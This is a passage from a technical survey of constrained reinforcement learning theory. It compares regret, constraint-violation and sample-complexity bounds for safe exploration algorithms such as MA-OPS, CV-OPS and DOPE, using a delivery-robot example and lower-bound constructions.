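Since $\rho^+ \ge \rho$, MA-OPS ends up in both cases with a baseline whose margin is no less than half the Slater margin. The episodes of the search are safe too, because MA-OPS mixes each new policy with the old baseline by the S-OPS rule. It updates its estimates only after episodes in which it followed the new policy.

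The length of the search follows from the gap $\Delta = \rho^+-\rho^-$. As long as the search continues, $\rho^-$ is less than half of $\rho^+$, so the gap exceeds $\rho/2$. The gap comes from estimation errors, which add up to at most $C\sqrt n$ over $n$ exploratory episodes, where $C$ depends on the size of the problem. Hence

$$\frac{n\rho}{2} < C\sqrt n \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n < \frac{4C^2}{\rho^2}, \qquad \sum\Delta \;\le\; \frac{2C^2}{\rho}.$$

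The learner also has to play the old baseline between exploratory episodes. When $w>b$, the mixing rule requires an average of $\lambda/(1-\lambda) = (w-b)/d$ baseline episodes per exploratory episode, which is at most $\Delta/d$. Summing over the search gives a total of order $1/(d\rho)$ baseline episodes. Since $d\le\rho$, this bound also covers the number of exploratory episodes.

With the factors of $S$, $A$ and $H$ included, the search takes order $S^2AH^4/(d\rho)$ episodes, which is DOPE's waiting period with one $d$ replaced by $\rho$. For the robot with $d=0.1$, that is 14 million shifts instead of 288 million, again ignoring constants and logarithms. After the search, the larger margin lets the robot use its baseline less often. If the corridor becomes the baseline and a candidate has a cost bound of 8, the baseline probability is 0.6 instead of 0.97.

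The regret in terms of $K$, $d$ and $\rho$ is

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{\sqrt K}{\rho} + \frac{1}{d\rho}\Big),$$

and a matching lower bound shows that no safe algorithm can improve this dependence by more than logarithmic factors. The supplied margin $d$ affects only the one-off cost of the search. For the robot with $d=0.1$, the term that grows with $K$ is 20 times smaller than in the improved bound for S-OPS.

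### Learning a baseline when nobody supplies one

If the engineer knows that a strictly safe policy exists but not which policy it is, the learner can search for one, but it may exceed the budget during the search. CV-OPS (constant violation optimistic policy search), also by Stradi and colleagues, limits the search to a fixed number of episodes.

CV-OPS runs two learning algorithms against each other. One chooses policies to reduce a weighted sum of the constraint costs, and the other puts more weight on whichever constraint the policies violate most. A strictly safe policy with margin $\rho$ would be $\rho t$ below budget in total after $t$ episodes, while the errors of the two algorithms add up to only about $\sqrt t$. The total observed margin therefore eventually exceeds a threshold that covers these errors. CV-OPS then stops searching and randomly draws one of the policies it has played.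 Averaged over the draw, this policy has a proven margin of at least $\rho/2$, and CV-OPS passes it to S-OPS as the baseline.

By this comparison, the search should take on the order of $1/\rho^2$ episodes, but logarithmic factors in the available learning algorithms raise the proven bound to $1/\rho^4$, so halving the margin can make the search 16 times as long. Every episode after the search is within budget, so the total positive violation is also of order $1/\rho^4$ and does not grow with $K$.

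CV-OPS has regret of order $\sqrt K$, better than FlexDOME's $K^{5/6}$. However, it has no guarantee for the last policy, and after the search it must solve a convex program over all plausible occupancy measures before each episode.

### The guarantees compared

The table gives the bounds without constants and logarithms. All the algorithms except CV-OPS have zero violation. In the last column, "changing" means that rewards may vary arbitrarily between episodes.

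| Algorithm | Must know in advance | Regret that grows with $K$ | Regret that does not | Positive violation | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Baseline and cost bound | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/d$ | $H^5S^3A/\min\{d,d^2\}$ | 0 | Fixed |
| DOPE | Baseline and its cost | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/d$ | $S^4H^9A/d^2$ | 0 | Fixed |
| DOPE+ | Baseline and its cost | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/d$ | $H^5S^3A/d^2$ | 0 | Fixed |
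| S-OPS, original bound | Baseline and its cost | $H^4S\sqrt{AK}/\min\{d,d^2\}$ | – | 0 | Changing |
| S-OPS, improved bound | Baseline and cost bound | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/d$ | $H^4S^3A/d$ | 0 | Changing |
| MA-OPS | Baseline and cost bound | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/\rho$ | $H^5S^3A/(d\rho)$ | 0 | Changing |
| CV-OPS | That a strictly safe policy exists | $H^4S\sqrt{AK}/\min\{\rho,\rho^2\}$ | Order $1/\rho^4$ | Order $1/\rho^4$ | Changing |

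The terms that do not grow with $K$ can dominate the bounds for a long time. For the robot with the corridor as its baseline, this term is about 20 trillion deliveries for DOPE and 4.3 million in the improved bound for S-OPS. Even the improved bound is not very informative for runs of realistic length. Its growing term is about $17{,}000\sqrt K$. A robot that never left the corridor would learn nothing but lose only 2 deliveries per shift, so its regret would stay below the S-OPS bound for the first 76 million shifts.

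## How many samples a near-optimal safe policy takes

If a robot learns in a simulator or a fenced-off test hall, its collisions during training may do no harm, and the engineer cares only about the final policy. The relevant measure is then sample complexity rather than regret or total violation. Sample complexity is the number of observations a learner needs to return a good policy with probability at least $1-\delta$.

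The literature uses two definitions of a good policy $\hat\pi$. Both require its reward to be near the optimum, $V_r^{\hat\pi} \ge V_r^{\pi^*}-\varepsilon$. They differ on the budget:

$$\text{relaxed feasibility: } V_c^{\hat\pi} \le b+\varepsilon, \qquad\qquad \text{strict feasibility: } V_c^{\hat\pi} \le b .$$

For the delivery robot and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the relaxed definition accepts any policy that chooses the lobby with probability between 0.375 and 0.625, while the strict definition accepts only probabilities from 0.375 to 0.5. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) uses the same pair of definitions for large problems with linear features.

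Neither definition limits what the learner does before it returns a policy. A robot could go through the lobby in most of its training shifts and still return a strictly feasible policy, but the zero-violation requirement applies to every policy the learner plays.

### Querying a simulator or living through episodes

Sample complexity also depends on how the learner gets its data. With a generative model, the learner can query any state and action and receive a next state sampled from the true transition probabilities. An online learner has to reach a state before it can try an action there, and a hard-to-reach state may take many episodes. Generative access is at least as useful as online access, because the learner can simulate an episode by making $H$ queries in a row from the initial state. Some software simulators allow queries at any state, but a physical robot doesn't.

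Most results for generative models concern discounted problems, in which $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$. When $\gamma = 0.95$, this equals 20, the length of the robot's shift.

### Estimating once, then planning many times

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, use one algorithm for both definitions. It assumes that rewards and costs are known, since the transition probabilities are the harder part to learn, and it proceeds as follows:

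1. Query each of the $SA$ state-action pairs $N$ times, and use the observed frequencies of next states as the estimated model.
2. Add a small random amount to every reward.
3. Replace the budget $b$ by $b'$, which is slightly larger than $b$ for relaxed feasibility and slightly smaller for strict feasibility.
4. Find the best policy $\hat\pi_t$ for the ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda_t c$ on the estimated model, then update the multiplier,
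$$\lambda_{t+1} = \mathrm{round}\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\lambda_t + \eta\,(\hat V_c^{\hat\pi_t} - b')\big]\Big),$$
where clipping keeps it between 0 and a cap, and rounding moves it to the nearest point of a fine grid. Repeat this $T$ times, starting from $\lambda_0 = 0$.
5. Return the mixture that draws one of the $T$ policies at random, each with equal probability.

The learner collects all its data in the first step. The multiplier in the fourth step may oscillate as it does in the primal-dual methods of 2020, but the oscillation is now harmless because the learner never runs the individual policies in the environment, and only their average matters.

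The random rewards and the grid are there for the proof. As in the online algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang, the grid limits the proof to finitely many MDPs. In each of them, the random rewards make it very likely that every state has a single best action, better than the next by a definite gap. Small changes in the estimated model then don't change the policy, so the proof can treat it almost as if it were fixed before seeing the data. This reduces the dependence on the number of states from $S^2$ to $S$.

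### The price of strictness

With $N$ samples per pair, the estimated values of the returned mixture are off by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{L}{N(1-\gamma)^3}},$$

where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. For relaxed feasibility, an error of order $\varepsilon$ is good enough. Vaswani and colleagues loosen the budget by $3\varepsilon/8$, so that $\pi^*$ still appears feasible on the estimated model, and solve for $N$. The total is

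$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\Big),$$

which matches the best possible rate for problems without constraints. The Slater margin $\rho$ doesn't appear. The looser budget creates room of order $\varepsilon$ by itself, and this is enough to bound the multiplier.

For strict feasibility, the algorithm tightens the budget by some amount $\Delta$, which has to be larger than the estimation error. Tightening costs reward, at most about $\Delta$ times the multiplier, and the multiplier can be as large as the order of $1/((1-\gamma)\rho)$. To lose no more than $\varepsilon$, the learner must choose $\Delta$ of order $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\rho$, and it must estimate costs to that accuracy. Putting $\Delta$ in place of $\varepsilon$ in the relaxed bound gives

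$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2}\Big) = \tilde O\Big(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\rho^2}\Big).$$

The same paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

Strictness therefore multiplies the number of samples by $1/((1-\gamma)^2\rho^2)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this factor is 100 for $\rho = 1$ and 10,000 for $\rho = 0.1$. It depends only on the ratio of the margin $\rho$ to the largest possible total cost, $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the margin were as large as that total, which is 10 at this $\gamma$, strictness would require no extra samples.

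The robot's margin is 2 out of 20, so its factor is 100. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are 192,000 and 19.2 million queries. With a budget of 3.2 bumps instead of 5, the margin would shrink to 0.2 and the strict bound would rise to 1.92 billion queries.

These factors apply to the hardest problems with a given margin, where the multiplier is as large as the margin allows. The robot's multiplier is only 1, and an engineer who knew this could ask for a relaxed policy with an error of 0.25 and a budget of 4.75. The returned policy would stay within 5 bumps and lose at most 0.5 deliveries, 0.25 from the error and 0.25 from the tighter budget. Finding it would take four times as many samples as the relaxed bound for $\varepsilon=0.5$, rather than 100 times as many.

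With $\delta = 0.01$, the constants in the proof multiply the robot's relaxed figure by about 270,000, which gives roughly 50 billion queries. The theorem also sets $T$ to about 6.7 billion rounds. The algorithm solves an MDP in each round, and sample complexity doesn't include that computation.

For strict feasibility, the algorithm needs $\rho$ as an input. If $\rho$ is unknown, the learner can estimate it to within a factor of 2 with on the order of $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\rho^2)$ additional queries.

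A mixture meets the budget only on average over the draw, so the robot has to draw a policy again before every shift. If it drew the lobby policy once and kept it, it would go over budget by 2 bumps every shift.

### Learning from episodes

Until 2026 it was unclear whether an online learner could match these rates. The algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang matches them, returning a relaxed policy after $\tilde O(SAH^3/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes and a strict one after $\tilde O(SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\rho^2))$. Its regret and signed violation both grow like $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$.

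The powers of $H$ match those of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the discounted bounds, although these bounds count episodes and the discounted ones count single transitions. They match because each episode provides $H$ transitions, but there is also $H$ times as much to learn, since the transition probabilities may differ at each of the $H$ steps. For the robot, the formulas again give 192,000 and 19.2 million, now counted in shifts.

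The conversion from regret to sample complexity is short. After $K$ episodes, the learner returns a mixture $\bar\pi$ of all the policies it has played. The reward and cost of a mixture are averages, so

$$V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\bar\pi} = \frac{\text{Regret}(K)}{K}, \qquad V_c^{\bar\pi}-b = \frac{\text{Signed violation}(K)}{K}.$$

Both are at most about $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$, which falls to $\varepsilon$ when $K$ reaches $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$. Although the signed sum of violations is a weak measure of safety during learning, it is the right measure for a mixture of policies.

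For a strict policy, the learner plans throughout with a budget tightened by $\Delta = \rho\varepsilon/(2H)$. This lowers the reward by at most $\Delta H/\rho = \varepsilon/2$ per episode. As in OptPess-PrimalDual, the total tightening eventually outweighs the errors in the signed violation, here once

$$K\Delta \;\ge\; \sqrt{SAH^3K} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad K \;\ge\; \frac{SAH^3}{\Delta^2} = \frac{4\,SAH^5}{\rho^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

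These guarantees don't protect bystanders during training. The planner uses the lowest plausible value for costs, and in the relaxed version it also uses a budget loosened by $\varepsilon/2$, so any single episode may exceed the budget. In the strict version, later episodes can offset earlier violations. The robot's budget is tightened by 0.025 bumps per shift. If it spent its first 100,000 shifts in the lobby, 2 bumps over budget each time, 8 million later shifts averaging 4.975 bumps could offset the excess. The mixture would then be strictly feasible even though each of the first 100,000 shifts exceeded the budget.

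A learner with a safe baseline policy can avoid such a start by using moderately more episodes. If we convert the regret of DOPE+ in the same way, its leading term gives $S^2AH^5/(d^2\varepsilon^2)$ episodes, and every policy used during learning is within budget. When the baseline is as safe as possible, so that $d=\rho$, this is only $S$ times the number of episodes that the strict learner of Liu, Li and Yang needs.

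### Average reward and several budgets

Some systems run without episodes and have no reason to discount the future, such as a sensor network with a limit on its average power. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study this case with a generative model. Reward, cost, $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ are now all averages per step, and two other quantities replace the horizon. The transient time $B$ bounds how long an agent takes, on average, to enter the set of states where it will stay for good. The bias span, which we write $W$ because the paper's letter $H$ already has another meaning here, is the largest total advantage that one starting state can have over another relative to the long-run average. The bounds are

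$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{SA(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big) \text{ relaxed}, \qquad \tilde O\Big(\frac{SA(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2\rho^2}\Big) \text{ strict}.$$

The factor for strictness, $1/\rho^2$, is the earlier factor in different units. A margin of 2 bumps in 20 steps is $\rho = 0.1$ per step, so the factor is again $1/0.1^2 = 100$.

The algorithm solves a discounted problem in place of the long-run average one. Measured per step, a discounted value differs from the long-run average by at most $(1-\gamma)W$, so $1-\gamma$ must be of order $\varepsilon/(B+W)$ for a relaxed policy. Substituting this into the general discounted bound would give $SA(B+W)/\varepsilon^3$. Wei and colleagues remove the extra $1/\varepsilon$ by assuming a limit on how much random variation in value can build up over time under any deterministic policy. The algorithm also needs upper bounds on $B$ and $W$ in advance.

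The output is again a mixture of policies, and strict feasibility here means only that the mixture meets the budget on average. An agent without episodes draws one policy from the mixture and follows it forever. A robot that drew the lobby policy would average 0.35 bumps per step against a budget of 0.25, with no later draw to offset the excess.

With $M$ budgets there are $M$ multipliers. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the discounted algorithm to this case and defines $\rho$ as the largest room that a single policy can leave in all the budgets at once. Its relaxed and strict bounds are $M$ and $M^3$ times the corresponding bounds for a single budget. If each multiplier can take $n$ values, the grid has $n^M$ points, and the logarithm of that number is proportional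 to $M$, which gives both bounds a factor of $M$. The strict proof later squares this logarithm, which adds the other factor of $M^2$.

The cubic growth is probably an artifact of the proof. Buckley and colleagues point out that the bound for an earlier method by Bai and colleagues grows only linearly in $M$, although it contains $1/(1-\gamma)^6$ instead of $1/(1-\gamma)^5$. At $\gamma=0.95$, the earlier bound is smaller when there are five or more budgets. For relaxed feasibility, the bound for an older method has only a factor of $\log M$, but it scales with $S^2$.

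| Setting | Unit | Relaxed | Strict | Factor for strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, generative model (Vaswani and colleagues) | Transitions | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\rho^2}$ | $\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\rho^2}$ |
| The same with $M$ budgets (Buckley and colleagues) | Transitions | $\frac{M\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{M^3SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\rho^2}$ | $\frac{M^2}{(1-\gamma)^2\rho^2}$ |
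| Episodic, online (Liu, Li and Yang) | Episodes | $\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\rho^2}$ | $\frac{H^2}{\rho^2}$ |
| Average reward, generative model (Wei and colleagues) | Transitions | $\frac{SA(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{SA(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2\rho^2}$ | $\frac{1}{\rho^2}$ |

### Bounds that depend on the problem at hand

Every bound in the table grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ because each has to hold for the hardest problem of its size. Easier problems may need far fewer samples. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in an MDP without constraints, a learner can stop early if the best action in each state is much better than the others, since it only has to confirm which one is best.

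That argument doesn't directly apply when there is a budget. The best policy usually randomises, and other policies are arbitrarily close to it, so no gap separates it from the rest. Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, find a gap by looking only at the corners of the linear program, of which there are finitely many.

Their algorithm first identifies an optimal corner. It deletes one state-action pair at a time, solves the estimated program again, and keeps the pair only if the best value clearly drops without it. Deleting the lobby lowers the robot's best reward from 12 deliveries to 10, so the test is reliable once the estimation error is below 1. A similar test identifies the budgets that limit the best value. The remaining pairs and budgets give a system of linear equations for the visit probabilities.

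Jiang and Ye solve these equations again in every round, using the budget that is left. Suppose the robot plans 1,000 rounds with 5 bumps each and has used 5.1 per round in the first 400. It has 2,960 bumps left for 600 rounds, so it now aims for about 4.93 per round. Because each new target makes up for earlier errors, the accumulated error grows only like $\log N$, and the average over all rounds is off by order $\log N/N$. If the learner instead estimated the coefficients and solved the equations once, the error would shrink only like $1/\sqrt N$.

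The resulting number of samples for a relaxed policy is

$$O\Big(\frac{(S+M)^3SA}{b_{\min}^2\,\xi\,\sigma\,(1-\gamma)\,\min\{\sigma^2,(1-\gamma)^2\Delta_{\mathrm{gap}}\}}\cdot\frac{\log^2(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{gap}}$ is the square of the smallest change in value that the deletion tests must detect, and $\xi$ is the smallest non-zero visit probability at the optimal corner. The smallest budget is $b_{\min}$, and $\sigma$ is small when the linear equations are nearly redundant. The analysis also assumes that every state has a zero-cost action.

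The $1/\varepsilon$ bound improves on $1/\varepsilon^2$ but depends more heavily on the other parameters. Even without constraints, it contains $S^4A/(1-\gamma)^4$, compared with $SA/(1-\gamma)^3$ in the worst-case bound. With 3 states and $\gamma = 0.95$, it is smaller than the worst-case bound only when $\varepsilon$ is below $\xi\Delta_{\mathrm{gap}}/540$, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Jiang and Ye extend the approach to episodes and to online learning, and *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) studies constraints that apply at each step.

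The other guarantees in this section hold with high probability for a single run. Jiang and Ye instead bound the expected reward and cost over all possible samples, so runs that end under budget can offset runs that end over it.

Suppose only the lobby's bump rate is unknown, and the robot estimates it from 10,000 steps before choosing how often to go there. In a typical run, its policy ends up over or under the budget by about 0.05 bumps. Averaged over many runs, these misses mostly cancel, leaving an average miss of about 0.001. Halving the average miss takes twice as many samples, while halving the typical miss takes four times as many.

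## What no algorithm can achieve

The guarantees so far are upper bounds, each showing what one algorithm can achieve. A lower bound applies to every algorithm, so it shows which factors in a guarantee come from the problem and which a better algorithm or proof might remove.

### Two problems that look alike

The usual proof constructs two problems that produce nearly the same data but require different policies. Until the learner has enough data to tell them apart, it behaves much the same in both, so it does badly in at least one.

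Stradi and colleagues use this argument to show that keeping violation low increases regret. For example, the delivery robot's shift could be a single trip, with a budget of 0.5 expected bumps. A trip through the lobby earns a reward of 0.5, and a trip through the corridor earns nothing. The corridor causes a bump with probability 0.4, so the Slater margin $\rho$ is 0.1. The robot could be in either of two buildings, which differ only in the probability that a lobby trip causes a bump. That probability is 0.50125 in building A and 0.5 in building B.

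In building B the robot should always take the lobby. In building A the lobby is slightly over budget, so a robot with zero violation has to take the corridor with probability at least

$$\frac{0.00125}{0.00125+0.1} \approx 1.2\%.$$

Over 10,000 trips through the lobby, the robot should expect 5,012.5 bumps in building A and 5,000 in building B. The difference of 12.5 is small compared with the standard deviation of 50, so the robot can't tell from the data which building it is in and must be cautious in both. In building B, it makes about 123 unnecessary corridor trips and loses 62 in reward. If the corridor's bump rate were 0.49, the margin would be 0.01, the probability of taking the corridor would rise to 11 percent, and the loss would rise to 556.

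For general $K$, the lobby in building A exceeds the budget by $\epsilon = 1/(8\sqrt K)$. The proof measures how far apart the data from the two buildings are by their KL divergence, which is at most $4K\epsilon^2 = 1/16$. Pinsker's inequality then implies that no event can differ in probability by more than 0.18 between the buildings. A robot that is almost always cautious in building A is therefore usually cautious in building B as well, where its regret is at least

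$$\frac K2\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\rho} \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt K}{32\rho}.$$

If the difference $\epsilon$ were much larger, the robot could soon tell the buildings apart, and if it were much smaller, the robot would hardly need the corridor.

A robot that always took the lobby in building A would accumulate a violation of only 12.5 bumps in 10,000 trips, or $\sqrt K/8$. A learner that may violate the budget by this much can ignore the difference between the buildings. Stradi and colleagues therefore state their bound for algorithms whose positive violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$. OptCMDP isn't one of them, and its regret bound doesn't contain $\rho$. The argument only adds up the excesses, so it also works for signed violation. This is consistent with OptPess-PrimalDual, which keeps the signed violation constant but has the factor $1/(b-c^0)$ in its regret bound.

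### The bound inherited from unconstrained learning

The example has one state and one step, so it cannot show how regret depends on $S$, $A$ and $H$. A second lower bound covers these. If every action has zero cost, a CMDP is an ordinary MDP, and a CMDP learner has to cope with that case too. As Yu and colleagues point out, the lower bound for unconstrained problems therefore carries over:

$$\text{Regret}(K) \ge \Omega\big(\sqrt{H^3SAK}\big).$$

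The symbol $\Omega$ omits constant factors from lower bounds, as $O$ does from upper bounds. Liu, Li and Yang reach this rate with an algorithm that bounds only signed violation.

Among the zero-violation algorithms for fixed rewards, DOPE+ has the smallest dependence on $H$ and $S$. Dividing its leading term by the lower bound gives

$$\frac{H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/d}{\sqrt{H^3SAK}} = \frac{H}{d}\,\sqrt S .$$

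When the baseline margin $d$ is a fixed fraction of $H$, only the gap of $\sqrt S$ mentioned earlier remains. For the original robot, with 20 steps per shift and the corridor as its baseline, the ratio is about 17. If the baseline margin were 0.1 instead, the ratio would be about 350.

The condition on $d$ also restricts the budget, because costs are never negative and so $d$ cannot exceed $b$. As the robot's shifts get longer, the margin can grow with them if the budget grows in proportion, but $H/d$ keeps growing if the budget stays at 5 bumps.

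The inherited bound comes from problems without any real constraint, so it leaves out any difficulty the constraint adds. A large ratio therefore doesn't mean that DOPE+ is far from the best possible algorithm.

### How a small margin magnifies estimation error

The strict-feasibility bound of Vaswani and colleagues shows how a constraint can make learning harder. They motivate it with a choice between two actions. One earns $H$ and exceeds the budget by $\rho$, and the other earns nothing and stays below the budget by $\rho$. The best policy that meets the budget on average chooses each action with probability $1/2$ and earns $H/2$ on average.

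Suppose the learner overestimates the cost of the second action by $e$ and knows everything else exactly. To meet the budget on its estimates, it has to choose the second action with probability

$$\frac{\rho}{2\rho-e} \approx \frac12+\frac{e}{4\rho},$$

which costs it about $He/(4\rho)$ in reward. With $H=20$ and an error of 0.2, the exact loss is 0.53 for $\rho=2$ and 2.5 for $\rho=0.5$. For $\rho=0.2$, the learner can't use the first action at all and loses the full 10.

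To lose no more than $\varepsilon$, the learner must therefore know the costs to within about $\rho\varepsilon/H$, the same accuracy that the strict-feasibility upper bound requires.

This calculation covers only a learner that plans directly from its estimates. To rule out every other method, Vaswani and colleagues build a larger problem. They state the constraint as a second reward, here called credit, which must reach a threshold. From the start, the agent can follow a fixed path to any of $S+1$ gates, and at each gate it has two options:

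- It can enter a work state, where it earns reward and some credit at every step until it drops out. The total credit falls slightly short of the threshold.
- It can enter a safe state, which earns no reward but exceeds the threshold by $\rho$.

The best policy mixes the two options. In the work states, the actions differ only in the probability of staying for another step. One work state has a single action of known quality. The other $S$ work states have $A$ actions each. One of these $SA$ actions may be slightly better than the known one, and the rest are slightly worse. The learner has to find out whether the better action exists.

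Suppose work earns a reward of about 20 and $\rho$ is 1. The known action falls short of the threshold by 1, so the agent can work half the time and earn about 10. If the better action falls short by only 0.9, the agent can work with probability $1/1.9$, or about 53 percent, and earn about 10.5. The 0.1 difference in credit therefore changes the reward by about 0.5.

A learner with relaxed feasibility and $\varepsilon=0.5$ doesn't have to search for the better action. It can use the known action 53 percent of the time and miss the threshold by only about 0.05. A strict learner may not miss it at all. To detect a credit difference of order $(1-\gamma)\rho\varepsilon$, it needs a number of samples of order

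$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\big((1-\gamma)\rho\varepsilon\big)^2} = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^5\rho^2\varepsilon^2}$$

for each of the $SA$ actions. If it tested one of them less often, it would return much the same policy whether or not that action was the better one, and would fail in one of the two cases. The total, $\Omega\big(SA/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\rho^2)\big)$, matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. The theorem applies when $\gamma$ is close to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is small.

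The result also suggests how much of the gap for DOPE+ a better algorithm could close. By the conversion in the previous section, a learner with zero violation and regret $C\sqrt K$ also solves the strict problem. Suppose that strict feasibility in episodic problems requires order $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\rho^2)$ episodes, the number that Liu, Li and Yang achieve. Then $C$ must be at least of order $H^{2.5}\sqrt{SA}/\rho$. DOPE+ would already have the best power of $H$ at any margin, and a better algorithm could only remove the factor $\sqrt S$ and replace $d$ with $\rho$. The episodic lower bound is still a conjecture, since Vaswani and colleagues prove theirs only for discounted problems.

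### A narrow feasible region and a poor baseline

A zero-violation learner depends on two margins: $\rho$, which belongs to the problem, and $d$, which belongs to the baseline that the engineer supplies. Zuo and Stradi separate their effects. They prove that for any safe algorithm there is a problem with these margins on which, with constant probability,

$$\text{Regret}(K) \ge \Omega\Big(\frac{\sqrt K}{\rho}+\frac{1}{d\rho}\Big).$$

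The first term comes from the two buildings above, with the baseline added as a third action. Even a learner with the safest possible baseline incurs it, because the data can never establish with certainty that the lobby is within budget. The term results from the narrow feasible region and grows with the length of the run.

The second term comes from another pair of buildings. The robot can now enter through the north or south door, and earns a reward of 1 either way. The budget is still 0.5 bumps per trip. In one building, the north door causes a bump with probability 0.4 and the south door with probability 0.7. In the other, these probabilities are swapped. The baseline earns nothing and causes a bump with probability 0.49. These values give $\rho=0.1$ and $d=0.01$.

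Until the robot knows which building it is in, its policy has to be safe in both. Adding the two budget constraints shows that it may then use the doors with a total probability of at most

$$\frac{2d}{\rho+2d} = \frac{0.02}{0.12} \approx 17\%.$$

About 50 trips through the doors are enough to tell a bump rate of 0.4 from one of 0.7 fairly reliably. At one such trip every six shifts, this takes 300 shifts, and the robot forgoes a reward of about 250. If the baseline's bump rate is 0.499 instead, $d$ falls to 0.001 and the robot may use the doors in only 2 percent of its shifts. The same 50 trips then take about 2,550 shifts.

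In general, the learner needs on the order of $1/\rho^2$ informative trips but may make only about $d/\rho$ per episode. It therefore has to wait for order $1/(d\rho)$ episodes, losing a constant amount of reward in each. A poor baseline causes this one-time loss. As $d$ approaches zero, the wait grows without limit, which is consistent with the impossibility result of Bernasconi and colleagues.

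For $\rho=0.1$ and $d=0.001$, the one-time term is 10,000, ignoring constants. The lasting term reaches the same size after a million episodes and is larger from then on. A better baseline with $d=0.1$ would cut the one-time term to 100 but leave the lasting term unchanged. To reduce the lasting term, the engineer would have to loosen the budget or make some policy safer.

The constants in the proof are small. For the second pair of buildings, the proven lower bound on regret is $1/(1152\,d\rho)$, only about 9 for these margins, so the theorem is useful for judging how regret scales rather than how large it is.

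MA-OPS attains both terms up to logarithmic factors. Its guarantee allows rewards to change arbitrarily, but the two lower-bound constructions use fixed rewards, so both terms are unavoidable even when rewards don't change. The constructions have a single state, one step and three actions, so the bound doesn't show how either term must depend on $S$, $A$ or $H$.

### The inverse-square term in bandits

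An earlier lower bound seems to contradict this result. For bandits with fixed reward distributions, Pacchiano and colleagues proved in 2025 that expected regret contains a term of order $(1-r_0)/d^2$ once $K$ is large enough, where $r_0$ is the baseline's average reward. With $d=0.001$ and $r_0=0$, $(1-r_0)/d^2$ is a million, while the one-time term of MA-OPS is 10,000 when $\rho=0.1$.

The margins explain the difference between the two bounds. According to Zuo and Stradi, the construction behind the inverse-square term has $d=\rho$, so no policy is safer than the baseline. In that case $1/d^2$ equals $1/(d\rho)$, and the bounds agree. The type of problem doesn't explain the difference, since the hard problems of Zuo and Stradi are also bandits with fixed rewards. Neither does the factor $1-r_0$, which only reflects that staying with a high-reward baseline adds little regret.

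When $d<\rho$, an inverse-square lower bound can't hold in general, because MA-OPS does better by first finding a safer baseline. In the example with two doors, the robot finds a policy with a margin of up to 0.1 after a few trips through the right door, so it no longer depends on the supplied margin of 0.001.

Comparing bandits with longer problems also requires a common scale. Bandit costs lie between 0 and 1, but an episode's cost can reach $H$, so Zuo and Stradi divide the margins by $H$. The original robot's margin of 2 bumps in 20 steps then becomes 0.1.

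### When an adversary chooses the costs

In all these problems, the costs follow a fixed distribution and the learner's difficulty is lack of data. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved in 2009 that if an adversary can change the costs from one episode to the next, no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation, even with perfect knowledge of the past. Regret here compares the learner with the best fixed policy that meets the budget on average over the whole run.

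A variant of the original robot shows why. The budget is 5 bumps per shift, and the corridor always causes 4 bumps and earns 10 deliveries. The lobby earns 14 deliveries and causes 7 bumps per shift during the first 500 shifts. In the next 500 shifts, one of two things happens:

- The crowd leaves, and the lobby causes only 3 bumps. Its average over the run is then 5, so the best fixed policy always takes the lobby and earns 14 deliveries per shift.
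- The crowd stays, and the lobby still causes 7 bumps. The best fixed policy then takes the lobby in one shift out of three.

The robot can't know during the first half which of these will happen. Let $x$ be the share of those shifts that it spends in the lobby. If the crowd stays, the robot can make up for earlier violations by taking the corridor in every remaining shift, and its signed violation is then

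$$500\,\big(2x-(1-x)\big)-500 = 500\,(3x-2).$$

To keep this at or below zero, $x$ must be at most 2/3. But if the crowd leaves, the robot has already lost at least $500\times\frac13\times4$, or about 667 deliveries. It can't recover them, because no policy yields more than 14 per shift. In a run ten times as long, both losses would be ten times as large, so no choice of $x$ keeps regret and violation sublinear in both cases.

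Changing rewards don't cause this problem, and S-OPS and MA-OPS allow them. If only the rewards change, the comparison policy has to meet the same budget constraint in every episode. When the costs change, it can exceed the budget in early episodes and offset this in later episodes with lower costs, but the learner cannot foresee those lower costs.

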